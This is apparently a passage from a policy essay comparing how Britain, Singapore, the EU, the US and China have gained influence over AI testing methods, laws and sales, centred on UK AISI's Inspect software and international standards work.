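The strongest evidence of adoption is for Inspect. Apollo Research, a British firm, had built its own testing software over about a year and used it for tens of thousands of test samples. After a three-month trial, it replaced that software with Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating other evaluators' work, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. METR, which is American, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that government institutes in other countries, including the United States, also use Inspect.

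Inspect gives Britain influence over practical matters, such as what a test log records and how easily one laboratory can repeat another's work, which matter to an auditor checking someone else's result. It does not give Britain influence over what is tested or what counts as a pass. The user chooses the test, and a government could use Inspect to check whether a model criticises the ruling party. The user also decides whether a refund agent that pays three false claims in a hundred is good enough.

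Singapore leads in some respects and follows in others. According to the AI Verify Foundation, it has mapped its governance framework to the American one so that companies active in both countries can more easily satisfy both. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the country's sandbox uses eleven principles, which organisers have matched to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Hiroshima Process code, a set of voluntary commitments from the G7 countries. A small country can win users for its tools by making them fit larger countries' frameworks, but those tools then partly spread the larger countries' work.

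The British government also learned from Singapore's pilot, citing it as an example in its 2025 roadmap when it explained why Britain should fund new assurance methods. Ideas for programmes can therefore spread faster than standards, because copying a programme doesn't require a committee's approval.

China's security standard has little appeal abroad because so much of it concerns political content that only Chinese law forbids. Chinese companies have had better prospects with surveillance technology. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that firms including ZTE and Dahua were proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt the agency's standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. Early drafts could therefore have a large effect on policy in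 these countries, though a proposal does not show that any of them changed its rules.

### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

Government institutes also tried to build influence together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. Several of these institutes had followed Britain's example, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain often helped set them up.

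The network produced some joint work. For example, Singapore and Japan released a report on joint tests in February 2025, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the change as part of a wider move away from the word "safety". The members later met in Seoul, where they worked on a shared document about good practice in evaluation, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*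 introduces.

The network has therefore survived with the narrower purpose of comparing test methods, which suits governments that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Its guidance is not binding and does not require members to accept each other's test results.

Britain's technical record probably helped it get its new post in the network, but its early spending may not have been decisive. The United States, which first chaired the network, was losing interest in international safety work by 2025. Britain might have got the post even with a much smaller institute, because the largest member no longer wanted it.

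### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, which showed how much Britain's testing depended on the US government. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason: "because they're American companies". UK AISI could not insist on access because it has no legal power to make developers share a model.

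Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is a long time in this work; Apollo Research, for example, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the institute's expertise changed minds in Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety efforts in general.

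The episode is the best evidence that where the leading developers are based matters more than money. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI, yet an American request was enough to delay British tests. It was not an isolated case. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A law requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain would put UK AISI in a stronger position, though a developer could respond by releasing its models there later than elsewhere.

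However, power over developers does not automatically spread a country's methods. Anyone can download Inspect, but foreign laboratories cannot adopt the White House's testing framework. The government disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Market size matters most for legal duties. The EU's first AI standard was more than a year late, but foreign companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe still have good reason to follow it. They could ignore a standard from a country where they have no customers, even if it were excellent. South Korea and Vietnam have passed laws that single out "high-impact" or "high-risk" systems, much as the EU's law does. The resemblance suggests European influence but does not prove it, since lawmakers might independently choose to regulate medical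 software more strictly than film recommendations.

### Quick ageing and easy copying

An early standard may be out of date before anyone can certify against it. The British roadmap gives this as a reason for caution about certifying assurance processes, because a firm that has paid for a certificate finds it harder to switch to a better method. It cites a 2021 survey in which security certification under the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average. Singapore's proposal could take three years just to become a standard.

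How much this matters depends on what the standard specifies. A list of 1,000 trick questions for refund agents will be useless once they are in a new model's training data. A rule that testers must report how many attempts they made, how they chose them and how uncertain the result is could last for decades. Singapore's proposal covers methods for benchmarking and red teaming, so it has a fair chance of lasting if it leaves out individual questions.

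Software is easier to keep current than a formal standard because its maintainers can change it without an international vote. UK AISI calls its playbook a snapshot and plans to keep updating it. Because the software changes, an auditor must record which version produced a result, or a later tester may not be able to repeat it.

Latecomers can also copy earlier work. UK AISI invites other organisations to use its playbook as a model for "building their own AISI". Suppose Britain spent £10 million on a testing platform and another government could install and adapt it for £500,000. The second government would avoid most of the expense and years of mistakes, but it would still need experienced staff and the trust of developers, which take longer to acquire.

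Whether copying is a problem depends on what the first government wanted. If Britain wanted its test methods to spread, copying is a success, because every foreign laboratory that installs Inspect makes those methods more common. Each free copy would be a lost sale if Britain wanted to sell testing software instead.

### Influence over methods, laws and sales

Judged separately, the three kinds of influence have gone to different places:

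| | Test methods used abroad | Legal duties abroad | Foreign sales by domestic firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Strong, through Inspect | Weak | Unproven |
| Singapore | Promising, through its ISO proposal | Weak | Unproven |
| EU | Modest, because its standards came late | Strong | Probably small, since most makers can assess themselves |
| US | Strong, through NIST's framework and private tests | Weak, with no federal audit duty to copy | Probably the largest, through SOC 2 |
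| China | Weak so far | Weak so far | Unproven |

Britain has chosen not to seek legal influence through its institute. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described practices it wants frontier developers to adopt, but said it was not trying to impose requirements. It hopes good practice will later feed into formal standards (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). The voluntary approach makes it easier for developers to cooperate, but they can stop at any time, and British methods will gain legal force only if lawmakers in other countries write them into law.

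The United States uses some of its influence to prevent other countries from imposing legal duties on American AI developers. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If it persuaded another country to drop an audit requirement, American developers would benefit, but auditors, including American ones, would lose work.

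Sales are the hardest outcome to connect to public investment. SOC 2, the best example of an assurance method that earns money across borders, had no government programme behind it. Britain was not early in some parts of the business. Its accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers was still a pilot a year after an American body had approved its first certifier. UKAS now calls this work a global project. The roadmap's argument that accreditation to international standards would help British firms sell abroad is plausible, but it depends on foreign customers trusting the standard, whoever wrote it.

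Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a more direct way to help British firms. UK AISI would set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, UKAS would certify the firms that met them, and public bodies would buy from those firms. They also argue that widespread use of Inspect would favour British firms, whose staff could work closely with its developers. The buying scheme would probably increase British firms' sales at home, but it could reduce their sales abroad if other governments copied it and reserved their own sensitive work for domestic firms. The advantage from Inspect is likely to be small, because it is free software that engineers in other countries can learn just as easily.

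### Did the spending cause the influence?

A country that invests early in AI testing usually has other advantages. Britain already had strong AI research, large accounting firms and a long history in standards before it created UK AISI. These strengths may have produced both the investment and the influence. In the earlier calculation, an £11 million programme had a 16% chance of leading to wide adoption. If the country would have had a 10% chance without it, the programme raised the chance by only six percentage points, and adoption would have to be worth about £183 million to justify the cost.

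UK AISI can hardly have created more than a few of Britain's 12,500 assurance jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link those jobs to the ecosystem that grew up around the institute and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. But the consultants' contract to count the jobs ended in March 2024, four months after the institute opened and before the roadmap and its fund.

Inspect, which Britain funded, is the strongest evidence that early investment leads to influence over standards. Apollo switched to it from software that already worked because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR also adopted it, despite having no British customers or regulators. Without the British spending, both would probably have continued with other software, and evaluators in different countries would find it harder to share tests. The security standard BS 7799 is an older British example, though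 it took ten years to become an international standard.

Singapore will be a better test than Britain of whether early investment brings influence. It has a small market and no leading frontier developer, so market size and domestic developers couldn't explain much of its success if other countries adopt ISO/IEC 42119-8. Skilled diplomacy could explain some of it, but diplomats also need a draft to promote. If other members replace most of the text, or publish the standard and then ignore it, the argument for early investment will lose its best current example.

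The examples of the EU and the United States support the objection that size and location matter more than early investment. The EU kept its legal influence despite missing its own deadlines, and Washington could interrupt British testing even though the American centre was much smaller and lacked a permanent director. China published detailed tests quickly, but they have seen little adoption abroad. Speed seems to help only when foreigners have a reason to want the result.

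On this evidence, a middle-sized country that wants influence should fund open test tools and engineers who attend standards meetings for years. It can reasonably expect other laboratories to use its methods, but it should not count on shaping foreign laws. A finance ministry that expects export earnings should first ask how many foreign customers have bought an audit because of the programme.
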